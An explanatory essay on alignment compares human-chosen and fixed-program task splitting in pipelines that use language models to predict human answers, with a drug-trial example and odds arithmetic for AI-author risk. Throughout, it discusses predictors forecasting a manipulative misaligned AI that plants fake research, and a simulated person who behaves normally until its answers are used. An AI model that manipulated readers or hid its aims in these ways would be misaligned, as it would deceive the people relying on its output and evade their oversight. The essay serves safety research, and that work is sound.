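# Human-chosen and fixed-program task decomposition in pipelines of predicted humans

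## What is a pipeline of predicted humans, and who decides how the question is split?

A pipeline of predicted humans is a way to answer a hard question with a language model. The model predicts what one person would write about one part of the question, then what another person would write about another part, and a final prediction combines the pieces. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Designs differ in who divides the question into parts. In some designs, each predicted person divides whatever question they receive, while in others a programmer fixes the whole division beforehand.

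### Predictors and conditionals

Developers begin training a language model by having it predict how each document in an enormous body of text continues. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose treating the finished model as a predictor too, one that forecasts which text would appear in the world, given the text in front of it. They compare it to a model that forecasts what a camera will record. That model must represent much that the camera never films, because the unfilmed parts of the world affect the filmed ones. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which events turn into web pages and web pages into training data.

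A conditional is the text, or other evidence, that the predictor takes as already observed. If the top of the page has a medical journal's name and an article title, the model predicts how an article with that title in that journal would continue. Conditionals can only be observations, and this limit matters a great deal for pipelines. A designer can put a doctor's name at the top of a page, but that doesn't mean a doctor wrote it, so the predictor has to infer the likely author from everything else on the page.

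Hubinger and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it produced an essay explaining that no single solution exists, which is a good prediction of the text that follows most such headings. They then used a better conditional, presenting the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group. The model made a better attempt, or at least a more confident one, claiming a full solution and beginning to outline it.

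Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model is still largely a predictor after companies train it further to be a chatbot. The first stage of training yields a model that can simulate many characters, and the later stage selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. The three researchers are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a plain question to a chatbot is a request for text from an AI character, so a pipeline that needs human answers has to specify a human. The predicted human is the person whose answer the designer wants the model to predict, and a step is a single request for one such answer.

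### The risk in asking for too much

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to explain the main danger. Suppose the conditional is a record of an exceptionally strong game. In 1990, the most likely explanation was that exceptional human players had met. By 2022, a record of the same moves almost certainly came from a chess engine, because the population of players able to make them had changed. The stronger the game, the more probability the forecast gives to a machine having played it. The same applies to the authorship of a research paper far beyond anything people have managed.

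AI-author risk is the chance that the predictor forecasts what a misaligned AI would write instead of what a person would write. Only some AI authors might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their users would reject, but those might write to manipulate the reader. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a request for a full solution to alignment, dated one year ahead. People are so unlikely to produce one in that time that a deceptive AI planting a fake becomes a serious alternative explanation for the page. Such a forecast could do damage even if the predictor is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human researcher trying as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and point out that trusting that researcher would be highly unwise.

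Stories about misaligned AI are also enough; the training data doesn't have to contain a real one. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with half a sentence about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips, the stock example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in the later training encouraged that goal. Because they introduced the secret goal themselves, the example is better evidence of where such material comes from than of how often it appears.

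Meanwhile, AI authorship has become more common. According to Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), one in ten webpages showed signs of AI authorship in July 2026, as did over a third of the pages published since the release of ChatGPT. Most of these pages are presumably harmless product copy, so the figures help estimate how likely a text is to have an AI author but provide hardly any evidence about how likely it is to have a misaligned one.

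Models can also tell human text from AI text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave leading models one text at a time and asked whether a human or an AI wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. In a smaller sample of texts that people had written in their own words from AI-supplied ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 detected the AI's ideas in 98%, so making the prose sound human may not prevent detection.

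Those are answers to a direct question, though, and a predictor that is continuing a text isn't asked one. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked inside six open-weight models and their further-trained versions. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states separated human from AI texts in German well, so the information is present there, even though the models' own answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Neither study tested whether this information changes what a model writes next, which is what AI-author risk depends on. An older observation by Hubinger and colleagues is closer to such a test. They had a GPT-3.5 model write an essay on the future of AI and then complete a line naming its author, and it wrote "an AI writer". When the same line came before the essay, the model gave the name Sophia. They concede that the model's later training may have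 biased it towards the "AI writer" reply.

### Asking for less

Hubinger and colleagues list several remedies, including conditionals that describe a world where AI progress has stalled. The last is to ask for less, which means accepting that requests for anything beyond what people would plausibly write are unsafe, and not making them. To decide how much to ask for, they suggest that the designer order conditionals from likely to unlikely, measure output quality with each, and stop as soon as it stops improving. Going further adds risk without improving the output, because the model has no further ability to draw out.

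The safe limit is somewhat debatable. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning can raise it from the work of a median person to the work of the best group of people anyone could conceive of. Many questions are too hard even for that group, and many more are too hard for one person to answer in one sitting.

Splitting a big question into parts is meant to make up the shortfall. If a competent person could handle each part, the combined answer may be one that no single person would have written. *Factored Cognition*, part of a tutorial from the non-profit research group Ought, gives the approach its usual name and describes it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks.

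Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about most versions of this. They see promise in many separate runs in parallel, but they worry about passing one run's output to another, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is itself a sign of AI, and the improbability can compound from step to step. Any pipeline with a merge step, which combines the answers to the subquestions into one answer, passes some outputs this way. The advice to ask for less therefore supports splitting the question but also gives a reason to doubt it.

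### Letting the predicted human choose

The best-known scheme in which people choose their own splits is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) defines it using a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. For any question, the machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the result as effectively a massive tree of humans who consult each other.

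Nobody can build that, so Christiano's practical version replaces perfect imitation with a prediction algorithm P. He defines HCHᴾ as "P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ", and warns that this is totally different from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH as a whole, P would have to forecast the output of an astronomically large organisation in one step, whereas each prediction in HCHᴾ covers only one person who has been given some answers. The advice to ask for less depends on the same difference.

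A human-chosen tree is an HCH-style pipeline in which each predicted human decides whether and how to split the question received. Nothing in Christiano's definition stops the consulting from going on for ever, so a working version needs a depth limit, a cap on how many times a question may be split again. In outline:

```
function tree(question, file, depth):
    notes = []
    while depth > 0 and length(notes) < max_questions:
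        move = predict_person(question, file, notes,
                              "Ask one subquestion, or answer.")
        if move is an answer:
            return move
        notes.append(move, tree(move, file, depth - 1))
    return predict_person(question, file, notes, "Answer.")
```

Each call to `predict_person` is one step. The predicted human sees the question, a file of material and any notes so far, then either answers or asks one subquestion. Each subquestion starts the same procedure with one fewer level of depth. When the levels or questions run out, the person must answer using the material and notes available. With a depth limit of 2 and three questions each, a run takes at most 25 steps, or just one if the first person answers immediately.

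Ought's *Recursive amplification* has working code of this kind, though it splits questions a little more crudely. While any depth remains, the model always generates subquestions, all at once. Ought leaves it as an exercise to let the model decide whether to split, or choose the next subquestion based on earlier answers. The outline above includes both choices, and they are a large part of what lets the predicted human decide how the question is split.

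### Letting the designer choose

In a fixed program, a designer's code sets the subquestions, their order and the way the answers are joined before the predictor forecasts anyone. For the question "Does this drug trial show that the drug works?" it might look like this:

```
function program(file):
    questions = ["How did the trial assign patients to groups?",
                 "Did the control group get a convincing placebo?",
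                 "How many patients dropped out of each group?",
                 "How large was the effect, and how certain?"]
    notes = []
    for q in questions:
        notes.append(q, predict_person(q, file, [], "Answer."))
    return predict_person("Does this drug trial show that the drug works?",
                          no file, notes, "Answer.")
```

Every run takes five steps. The four people who answer the subquestions know nothing about one another, and the fifth person, who merges their answers, sees only those answers. A designer could also show the fifth person the file, or replace that person with a rule written in code. Neither change would let anyone in the pipeline ask a new question.

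In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) built programs for reading drug trials. One works out whether a trial used a placebo. It lists the groups of patients and checks whether any looks like a placebo group, separately asks the placebo question about each paragraph of the paper, and then combines the two verdicts. The team modelled these steps on how they read such papers themselves. They also rewrote their programs after studying the failures, so "fixed" here means settled before a run begins, and a program can still change between runs. In their taxonomy of such systems, the "designer" is whoever decides how the steps fit together, which may be the developer, the user, the model or some mixture.

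Either a person or a fixed program can split the question in the same pipeline. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe a person who picks subquestions one after another, gets answers from a model, and composes the final answer, while a second model learns to predict the person's choices. In their experiments on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, they replaced the person with a hard-coded splitting algorithm. They acknowledge that the results give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

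Engineers who build products from language models make much the same distinction, though their systems don't involve predicted humans. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" for a system in which predefined code directs the model's calls, and "agent" for one in which the model directs its own process. It recommends fixing the subtasks when a job divides cleanly and letting a central model choose them when nobody can foresee what the job will need. This is sensible advice about cost and accuracy, but it doesn't address whose writing the model is predicting, so it can't settle the choice for a pipeline whose safety depends on that.

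### One drug trial, both ways

Suppose the file for the drug trial holds the published report and the entry the researchers made in a public registry before they started. The fixed program sends out its four questions. The answers are that a computer assigned the patients at random, the control group took an identical-looking pill, few patients dropped out of either group, and symptom scores improved by a worthwhile amount. The person at the merge step reads these four good answers and writes that the trial shows the drug works.

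In the human-chosen tree, the first predicted human reads the file before asking anything. This person also wants to know about randomisation, but notices that the report emphasises symptom scores and asks a question no designer planned: did the researchers change the main outcome after registering the trial? Even if a drug is useless, researchers who measure twenty outcomes can expect about one to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, and they can then present that one as the main result. A second predicted human compares the report with the registry entry and finds that the entry lists hospital admissions as the main outcome. The second asks a third whether the switch came before or after anyone had seen the results. It came after, so the answer at the top of the tree is now that the trial does not show very much.

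The example favors the tree because the program's author did not think to check for the flaw. If the flaw had been a lopsided dropout rate, the program would have included a question about it on every run, whereas a predicted human with a hunch about the registry might have used all their questions on that. A designer who learns of the missed switch can add a fifth question for next time, but that won't help with the next unexpected flaw.

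### What the comparison has to test

The believable-prediction test assesses, for each step, how plausible it is that a real person would be in that situation, with that question and those notes, and would write the answer the designer hopes for. The less plausible this is, the more plausible it becomes that an AI wrote the answer. A reader counting dropouts in a trial report is in a familiar situation. It is stranger for someone to be two levels down in a tree of consultations with notes from predicted colleagues, or to receive four tidy answers and no file.

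In the test for spread of harm, we assume that something has already gone wrong. For example, the trial report may contain a passage that its authors wrote to mislead readers, or one step may have returned the text of a misaligned author. We then examine how far the damage can spread, and whether it can change the questions that later steps receive as well as the answers they give.

A pipeline's reach is the hardest problem it can solve when every step goes as intended. Reach must be judged together with safety. Christiano already saw a tension between the two in HCH, because putting a cautious person at each step makes the system more likely to serve that person's interests but also limits what it can do.

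## Which arrangement gives the predictor a more believable situation to predict?

At each step the designer has to put a person in some situation and let the predictor infer from the page who is writing. For the drug trial, the fixed program's third question could appear under the report like this:

> Reviewer's form, item 3. How many patients dropped out of each group? Give the page number.

People who assess medical trials fill in forms much like this one, so the predictor has plenty of real text to go on. The matching page for a human-chosen tree, if it follows Christiano's definition of HCH, is harder to write:

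> Hugh has until five o'clock to decide whether this trial shows that the drug works. A machine on his desk answers any question as Hugh would if he had the machine.

Nobody has ever been in Hugh's position. The closest real texts are alignment researchers' discussions of HCH, and perhaps some science fiction. The page also implies that powerful AI exists, since nothing else could imitate a man that well. Hubinger and colleagues would like a conditional to make the existence of such AI unlikely.

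A designer can disguise the tree by replacing the machine with colleagues. Hugh becomes a lead reviewer who emails questions to his staff, and the page is more believable because this is ordinary office life. But a man writing to colleagues writes things like "can you check the point I raised on Monday?", and the next predicted human doesn't know what happened on Monday. A Hugh who is writing to the machine has a reason to spell everything out, so the honest description should produce better subquestions.

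The designer of a tree also can't see most of its pages in advance, because predicted humans write the subquestions during the run. With a fixed program, the designer can show all five pages to real reviewers beforehand and ask them whether the pages look like normal work.

Fixed programs can still produce strange pages. The placebo program of Reppert and colleagues, for example, processes a paper one paragraph at a time, but hardly anyone hands a reviewer a single paragraph about statistical software and asks whether the trial used a placebo. Such a page looks like an exam item or data prepared for a machine. The fixed program's advantage therefore depends on its questions being ones that people really get, with enough of the file attached to make sense of them.

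### When the page looks like a prompt

Hubinger and colleagues list several ways a conditional can fail that they regard as minor, meaning they probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe. One is that the predictor treats the page as a prompt. If the page is unlikely enough as a real document, the best explanation may be that somebody wrote it to get an answer from a language model. The predictor might then extend the prompt instead of answering it.

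They consider hiding the fact that the page is a prompt, for example by attaching dates and web addresses to every training document and then to the conditional. They doubt that hiding it can work, because some features of the real world are easier to check than to fake. They would prefer a model that predicts what would follow if the page were genuine, even though it may well detect that the page is a prompt. They expect AI companies to work on this anyway, since a model that only lengthens prompts isn't useful.

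Both arrangements are exposed to this failure, since Hugh's machine and the placebo question with its lone paragraph both look like something out of a prompt. But the failure is easier to catch in a fixed program. If the predictor should return dropout numbers and returns more instructions instead, the designer can see that something has gone wrong. In the tree, a step should often return another question. A predictor that is only continuing the prompt might also return a question, so the pipeline would pass it on.

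### When the model wrote the page itself

The predictor may also treat the text it is given as its own output. Hubinger and colleagues point out that prediction then no longer constrains what the predictor writes, because any continuation it produces correctly predicts its own output. The risk is highest when a pipeline feeds the predictor's text back to it.

In the example fixed program, only the merge step contains text from the model. In the example tree, which has a depth limit of 2, model-written text appears in 24 of the 25 steps of a full run, because the model writes every subquestion as well as every answer. The exception is the first step, when Hugh has the user's question and no notes.

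G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether models react to their own text by measuring how certain a model is about each next word as it reads. They gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, replies that it and four other chat models had written to the same 20 prompts. It was considerably more certain when reading its own. When they tried every pairing of the five models, each was most certain about its own text. The base version of Llama, which has had only the first stage of training, showed no such difference. The effect was roughly absent in models with 2 billion parameters and largest at 70 billion.

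When the researchers told all five models to write as pirates or as scientists, each model was still most certain about its own version of the character. Calling the writer "the second reviewer", another human role, probably wouldn't change that either.

This is weaker than recognition in the everyday sense. Part of the effect comes from an internal signal of how surprising the latest word was, which is usually low for a model's own phrasing. Studies that ask models directly whether they wrote a text have mixed results. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models, most of which rarely claimed any text as their own and scored below a 90% baseline. Their guesses about which of the ten had written a text were close to chance. But *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites earlier work in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text across several tasks, while the base version did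 poorly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes mixed results in earlier work. One team found some ability and could train models to be very good at it, but another used different prompts and found that models simply picked whichever answer seemed best.

The predictor in a pipeline never has to identify who wrote the notes, so the change in certainty is the more relevant finding. It gives a tree's designer some reason to prefer a base model. G. and Lindsey speculate that this kind of recognition could help models suspect that they are being tested, but they did not measure how often models do.

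### When the predicted human notices

A simulated person could also discover the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine running a company by simulating interviews with Bill Gates. After enough oddly specific questions about one firm, the simulated Gates might work out their purpose, and nobody knows how he would react. Small inconsistencies in the text could reveal the simulation, but a sufficiently unlikely situation is evidence of it even when every detail is consistent.

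Hugh can suspect that he is a prediction even if he notices no inconsistencies. He reads on his page that a machine answers as he would, so he can ask whether he is the man at the desk or a prediction inside the machine. The full 25-step run contains 13 predicted people, and 12 of them exist only because another one asked a question. A Hugh who knows the layout should conclude that he is probably a prediction. The reviewer who is counting dropouts sees nothing to suggest this, although the person at the merge step might.

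It is less clear that Hugh's discovery would do harm. Many real people think they may live in a simulation and still go to work. Hubinger and colleagues see a problem only if the simulated person starts to behave differently from the real one, especially by trying to influence the world outside. A cooperative Hugh might even do better work once he understood that another Hugh was waiting for a self-contained answer. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* presents a stronger concern, that a simulated person who cares about the outside world could behave normally until there are signs that the answers are actually being used. It suggests describing the person as very sceptical of the simulation hypothesis, but concedes that every added condition can take the page further from the ordinary world. This solution would work especially poorly for Hugh, because he would have to doubt that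 anyone could simulate him while using a machine that simulates him.

### When the predicted human has to plan

Even if the page is believable and nobody notices anything, the predictor may still forecast a timid planner. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) explain why with a card game in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. In each of three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. A hand that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player picks later, and all other hands lose. The best plan is to pick diamonds every time.

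Now train a predictor on players who pick at random, and ask it which card a winning player starts with. Half of the players start with a diamond, but only a quarter of those go on to pick two more, so 1/8 of all players win with diamonds. The other half start with a heart and win half the time, which is 1/4 of all players. Therefore

P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3.

The forecast is perfectly accurate for the players in the data, but an agent that follows it will start with a heart two times out of three. This is a mistake, because if the agent had started with a diamond, it would have picked two more and won, as every winner who started with a diamond did. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. The simulated agent chooses its first move as if someone less competent were going to make the later ones, so it avoids plans that need several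 good moves in a row.

They measure the incoherence of a policy π, which is a rule giving the probability of each action a in each state s, as

κ(π) = Σₛ D_KL( π(a | s, win) ‖ π(a | s) ).

Here D_KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The sum is zero when conditioning on a win no longer changes what the agent does. More data of the same kind won't reduce the sum, since the forecast was already right, but retraining the predictor on its own winning games does. In the card game, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on an optimal policy, provided that the original players gave every action some chance.

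Splitting a question has a similar structure. The first predicted human in the tree can answer immediately and do reasonably well, or start a line of questions about the registry entry that helps only if the later questions are good too. Many people in the training data who start such an inquiry presumably get distracted or run out of time. If the page indicates that the final answer was good, the predictor may therefore favour the immediate answer, even though it would have predicted good follow-up questions. The tree then stays shallow on the questions that most need depth. In a fixed program, the code specifies the later questions, so no predicted human has to count on them.

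Extending this to splitting is an inference, because Douglas and colleagues experimented only with small models on simple games. In one experiment they trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and asked it for winning moves against a random opponent. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. When the model moved first, its average score was 0.71, rising to 0.82 after retraining on its own games and 0.83 after a second round. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The rise doesn't contradict their theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, but it leaves unclear how much of the improvement in score came from better coherence.

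Their other experiment concerns a related fault, auto-suggestive delusion, in which a predictor treats its own output as evidence of something a real person would have seen. They trained a model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting of the last five switches changed from game to game, and only the experts knew it. Because the experts made no mistakes, when the model flipped a switch by guesswork, it predicted that the switch was now right. Retraining the model on its own attempts cut the measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but barely changed how often it found the code (16.3% before, 17.1% after).

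A tree creates more opportunities for this delusion. A real reader asks "Why did the researchers change the main outcome?" after noticing that they changed it. If the predictor generates that question when the file shows no such change, it may treat the question as evidence of one in the next step. A designer's questions can also contain false assumptions, but the designer can find those questions and reword them once for all later runs.

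Retraining a predictor on its own outputs fixes both faults, but it also means training the predictor on AI-written text. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this makes the predictor more likely to predict an AI author. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes leave the faults in place to limit what simulated agents can do.

### How well models predict people

All of this assumes that the predictor forecasts people accurately when given a believable page. The most ambitious attempt to build such a predictor is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained Llama 3.1 70B further on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, using 90% of the 60,092 participants for training and the rest for testing. When their scores are converted to probabilities, Centaur typically gave about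 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. Centaur also beat Llama on logical reasoning problems, a subject they had left out of its training.

In those tests, Centaur always had the person's real earlier choices to work from, whereas a predictor in a pipeline has only its own earlier output. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a gambling task to show how much this can matter. One option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 turns the odds swap. A model that always repeats the last choice predicts people quite well, because people mostly repeat themselves, but it never switches when it plays on its own. Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices better than Llama but adapted to the swap less well when it ran on its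 own choices, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all.

The Centaur team had also tried this kind of run on another gambling task. Centaur averaged 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and found that Centaur missed the pattern the task was designed to reveal, which is that people explore more when they have more turns left. The results suggest that similar total scores can hide different choices. For pipelines, the disagreement between the two teams' findings matters most in a tree, where each choice of question depends on a history that the predictor generated.

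Predicting a particular person is harder still. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model the answers of 1,784 people to more than 500 questions each, then compared its forecasts with what the same people said in 19 new studies. The forecasts scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 with only demographic details, 0.734 with no personal information, and 0.629 with random answers. The correlation between forecasts and actual answers averaged just 0.20.

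Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed data from that project and three others to find out where the accuracy comes from. They separated the average answer to each question from each person's departure from it. In all four datasets, predicting the average human answer for everybody was more accurate than using the language model. Erratic answers alone don't explain this, because in one dataset, where people had answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation in their departures from the average was stable. The model captured about a tenth of the largest stable part, which is how a given person differs from others on a given question.

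These studies cover survey answers and simple choices, so they are only a rough guide to forecasts of expert writing. Still, their results matter less for a fixed program, where the predictor has to predict what a competent reviewer would write, and a typical competent reviewer is good enough to count dropouts. HCH is supposed to be trustworthy because Hugh is, but the predictor may well supply an average person under Hugh's name. A designer could settle for a generic careful person in the tree, but people differ more in what they would ask next than in how they count, so the typical next question might not be the one about the registry.

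### Does a chat-trained model still predict people?

Most models that a designer can easily use have been trained further as chatbots, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward replies that people rate highly. Hubinger and colleagues use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that a model trained this way is still a predictor. On this view, RLHF conditions the model as a very long prompt would, and the model predicts the text that would follow. The alternative is that RLHF turns the model into an agent that pursues its own goal. If so, wording the prompt carefully gives no assurance about what the model will do.

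They find the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. It could fail if, for example, training keeps the goal-seeking machinery that the model used to predict helpful people and discards the rest of the prediction. In its favour, they cite a mathematical result that a common form of RLHF, which penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions, is in the ideal case equivalent to updating those predictions on new evidence. Even then, developers can't be sure which conditional they have fixed. "This is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same rewards, and neither describes a trial reviewer.

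The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is a later, related hypothesis in which the selected character is the Assistant. G. and Lindsey think training may do more than select a character. They propose that a chat model moves from simulating the Assistant towards "enacting" it, so that its output depends on whether it is continuing its own text. In their tests, the model was most certain when it both wrote and read as the default Assistant, which suggests that any predicted human is a less natural role for it. They mostly used short, simple prompts and Llama 3.1 70B, which is well behind the best current models.

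Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested three families of models on experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than the version with further training. The average gap was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of training. Among chat versions of the Qwen models, however, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Adding details about the participant, such as age and education, made almost no difference.

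Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the reverse in *SimBench*. They asked 45 models how groups of people would answer questions from 20 datasets. Among models with over 10 billion parameters, the chat versions did better than the base versions. The best model scored 40.8, where 0 is no better than treating all answers as equally likely and 100 is perfect. Chat training helped on questions where people largely agree but hurt on questions where they are divided.

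Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. Hu and colleagues had chat models state the percentage of people who would give each answer, whereas the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to each person's actual response. Describing a group is a different skill from answering as one of its members. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared chat and base versions in three model families. In each family, the chat version was worse at producing answers in the requested proportions, although the base versions weren't reliable either. A pipeline step needs one person's answer, so the evidence that favours base models is more relevant.

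The choice of model matters more for a tree than for a fixed program. The number of dropouts is the same whoever reports it, but there are many possible next questions, and chat models tend to make such open choices the same way each time. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each of eight prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For every prompt, the chat version of Llama repeated one topic far more often than the base version did. If Hugh behaves like this, he will open most inquiries into drug trials with the same question, and the tree will work much like a fixed program, except that nobody will have chosen its questions.

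## How does the chance of predicting an AI author add up over many steps?

Even a small risk of predicting an AI author at each step can add up over a pipeline with many steps, so a designer needs to know the total. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 forum post by james.lucassen and evhub (Evan Hubinger), has the most useful arithmetic. It covers the worst kind of AI author, a manipulative AI that already controls the predicted world and arranges events there so that people in the real world will read its text. The AI might do this because it suspects it is in a simulation, or because it wants influence in worlds where it doesn't exist. Faking some research would take it very little effort.

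### The odds rule

Let O be the odds that the predictor gives to such an AI before it reads the page. Suppose that, without the AI, people would meet the conditional with probability x. If the AI exists, it makes sure that the conditional is met, so that probability is 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

odds of an AI author = O × (1 / x) = O / x.

In an invented example, the prior odds of an AI author are one in a million. A request that people would fulfill once in 100,000 times then gives odds of 0.1, or a chance of about 9%, and one they would fulfill once in a million times gives even odds. Hubinger and colleagues expect the output to come from a malign superintelligence once a conditional is less probable than the predictor's baseline belief that one already exists.

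A sensible designer would stop well above the floor. james.lucassen and evhub compare the request with the designer's alternatives. If ordinary reviewers would judge the drug trial correctly nine times in ten, their odds of success are 9 to 1, and any conditional with x below 9 × O, or nine in a million in the example, is riskier than hiring them. This comparison still favors the predictor, because it counts a manipulated review as no worse than a mistaken one.

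### What the rule assumes

The rule depends heavily on the assumption that the AI always meets the conditional. Adam Jermyn, a co-author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, questioned that assumption in a comment on the post. If the AI has to guess what the designer will ask for, and is right with probability q, the odds are only O × q / x. Jermyn suggested choosing at random among ten equally useful conditionals, so that q would be at most 0.1.

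Lucassen replied with an example of four events that can't happen together, each with probability 1/8 and each equally helpful to the designer. If the designer picks one at random, x is 1/8 and q is 1/4, so the odds double. But the designer could instead ask for "one of these four events", which is just as helpful and has probability 1/2, so it also doubles the odds. Jermyn accepted the point and concluded that a designer should use the least specific condition that works. Lucassen still wanted a proof before giving up on randomising.

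Their exchange helps explain why an unlikely but ordinary detail need not make an AI author more likely. Suppose the page gives the reviewer's surname as Okafor, which would be true of perhaps one reviewer in 10,000. An AI with no advance knowledge of the page would also match the name one time in 10,000, so q / x is 1 and the odds of an AI author don't change. Setting q = 1 would instead multiply those odds by 10,000, which is absurd. The name also doesn't make the answer any better. A detail raises the odds of an AI author when people would rarely produce it and a manipulator would have a reason to, as with surprisingly good work.

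The rule also assumes that the predictor updates as Bayes' rule requires. In the study of German texts, Laubrock tested one part of this assumption by telling fairly small models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal observer would also multiply its odds for every text by 16. The base models' odds changed by a smaller factor, and those of most of the further-trained models changed by a larger one. Unlike a pipeline step, the test asked directly about authorship and stated the prior. The results are still a reason to treat O / x as a rough guide to scale rather than a forecast of what a particular model will do.

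Nobody knows the prior odds, and the relevant odds are the predictor's, which may differ from the designer's. Hubinger and colleagues think that uncertainty about what other AI companies are doing could alone make them quite high. Every result above scales with the prior odds O, so odds of one in a thousand would make each result a thousand times worse.

They suggest lowering the prior by predicting the past, when powerful AI was less likely to exist. The cleanest way is to train the predictor only on old data, but this makes it much less capable. Otherwise the designer has to condition a model trained on recent data on a past that never happened, and the model may infer that the page is fiction or that someone tampered with history. A page about a minor review committee in 2012 is unlikely to contradict anything in the training data, so this second approach might work for the drug trial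 if the trial is at least that old.

### Ten steps, isolated or chained

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, and people would meet the conditional at each step with probability 0.3. If the steps are isolated, meaning no page includes anything from another step, the odds of an AI author are about 3.3 in a million at each step. The total over all ten steps is about 3.3 in 100,000.

Suppose instead that the tenth page presents the nine earlier results as having suddenly appeared. People would have to meet all ten conditionals in the same world, with a probability of about 0.3¹⁰, or 5.9 in a million. The odds of an AI author are then about 0.17. That page is roughly 5,000 times as risky as all ten isolated steps together, and the 5.9-in-a-million probability is below the nine-in-a-million cut-off for hiring reviewers.

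The multiplication is only valid if the ten results are independent. Suppose the 0.3 is the chance that a good research team exists, and that such a team would reliably produce all ten results. Seeing one result then makes the other nine unsurprising, so x stays near 0.3 and the odds near 3.3 in a million. The same ten results can therefore be alarming or harmless, depending on whether the page gives one believable explanation for all of them. "The team has been at this since March" is a much better explanation than "These appeared overnight", if the work looks like what a team could do in that time.

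Waiting longer also adds risk. james.lucassen and evhub point out that if the predicted history goes on long enough, someone in it may build a misaligned AI even if none existed at the start, so ten years might be fine when a thousand would not. They list how to string runs together for long serial work as an open question, and doubt that simply inserting the earlier results and continuing would work.

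### One request or two

Splitting a request doesn't always make it safer. james.lucassen and evhub compare asking for two independent parts together with asking for each in its own run. Let n be the chance that the predicted world is untampered before any conditional, and let x₁ and x₂ be the chances that people would meet each part. The chance that the output is safe is

- together: n x₁ x₂ / (n x₁ x₂ + 1 − n)
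- separately: [n x₁ / (n x₁ + 1 − n)] × [n x₂ / (n x₂ + 1 − n)].

For n = 0.99 these formulas give:

| x₁ | x₂ | Safe if together | Safe if separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.898 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.978 |

The pattern follows from a little algebra. Write r for (1 − n) / n, the prior odds of tampering. The joint request is safe with probability 1 / (1 + r / (x₁x₂)), and the separate ones with probability 1 / [(1 + r / x₁)(1 + r / x₂)]. Multiplying out the second denominator and comparing it with the first shows that separate requests are safer exactly when

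x₁ + x₂ + r < 1.

So separate runs help when people would probably fail at both parts, but if people would probably manage both, separate runs only add a second chance of predicting an AI author.

In the drug trial, a competent reviewer could write the whole assessment. If the reviewer has a 0.9 probability of producing each of five parts, then with the earlier prior, one request for all five has odds of 1.7 in a million of predicting an AI author, while five isolated requests have total odds of 5.6 in a million. On these numbers, splitting the review makes it slightly less safe, though a designer might still split it to make it more accurate. The safety argument for splitting applies to work that no single person would plausibly produce.

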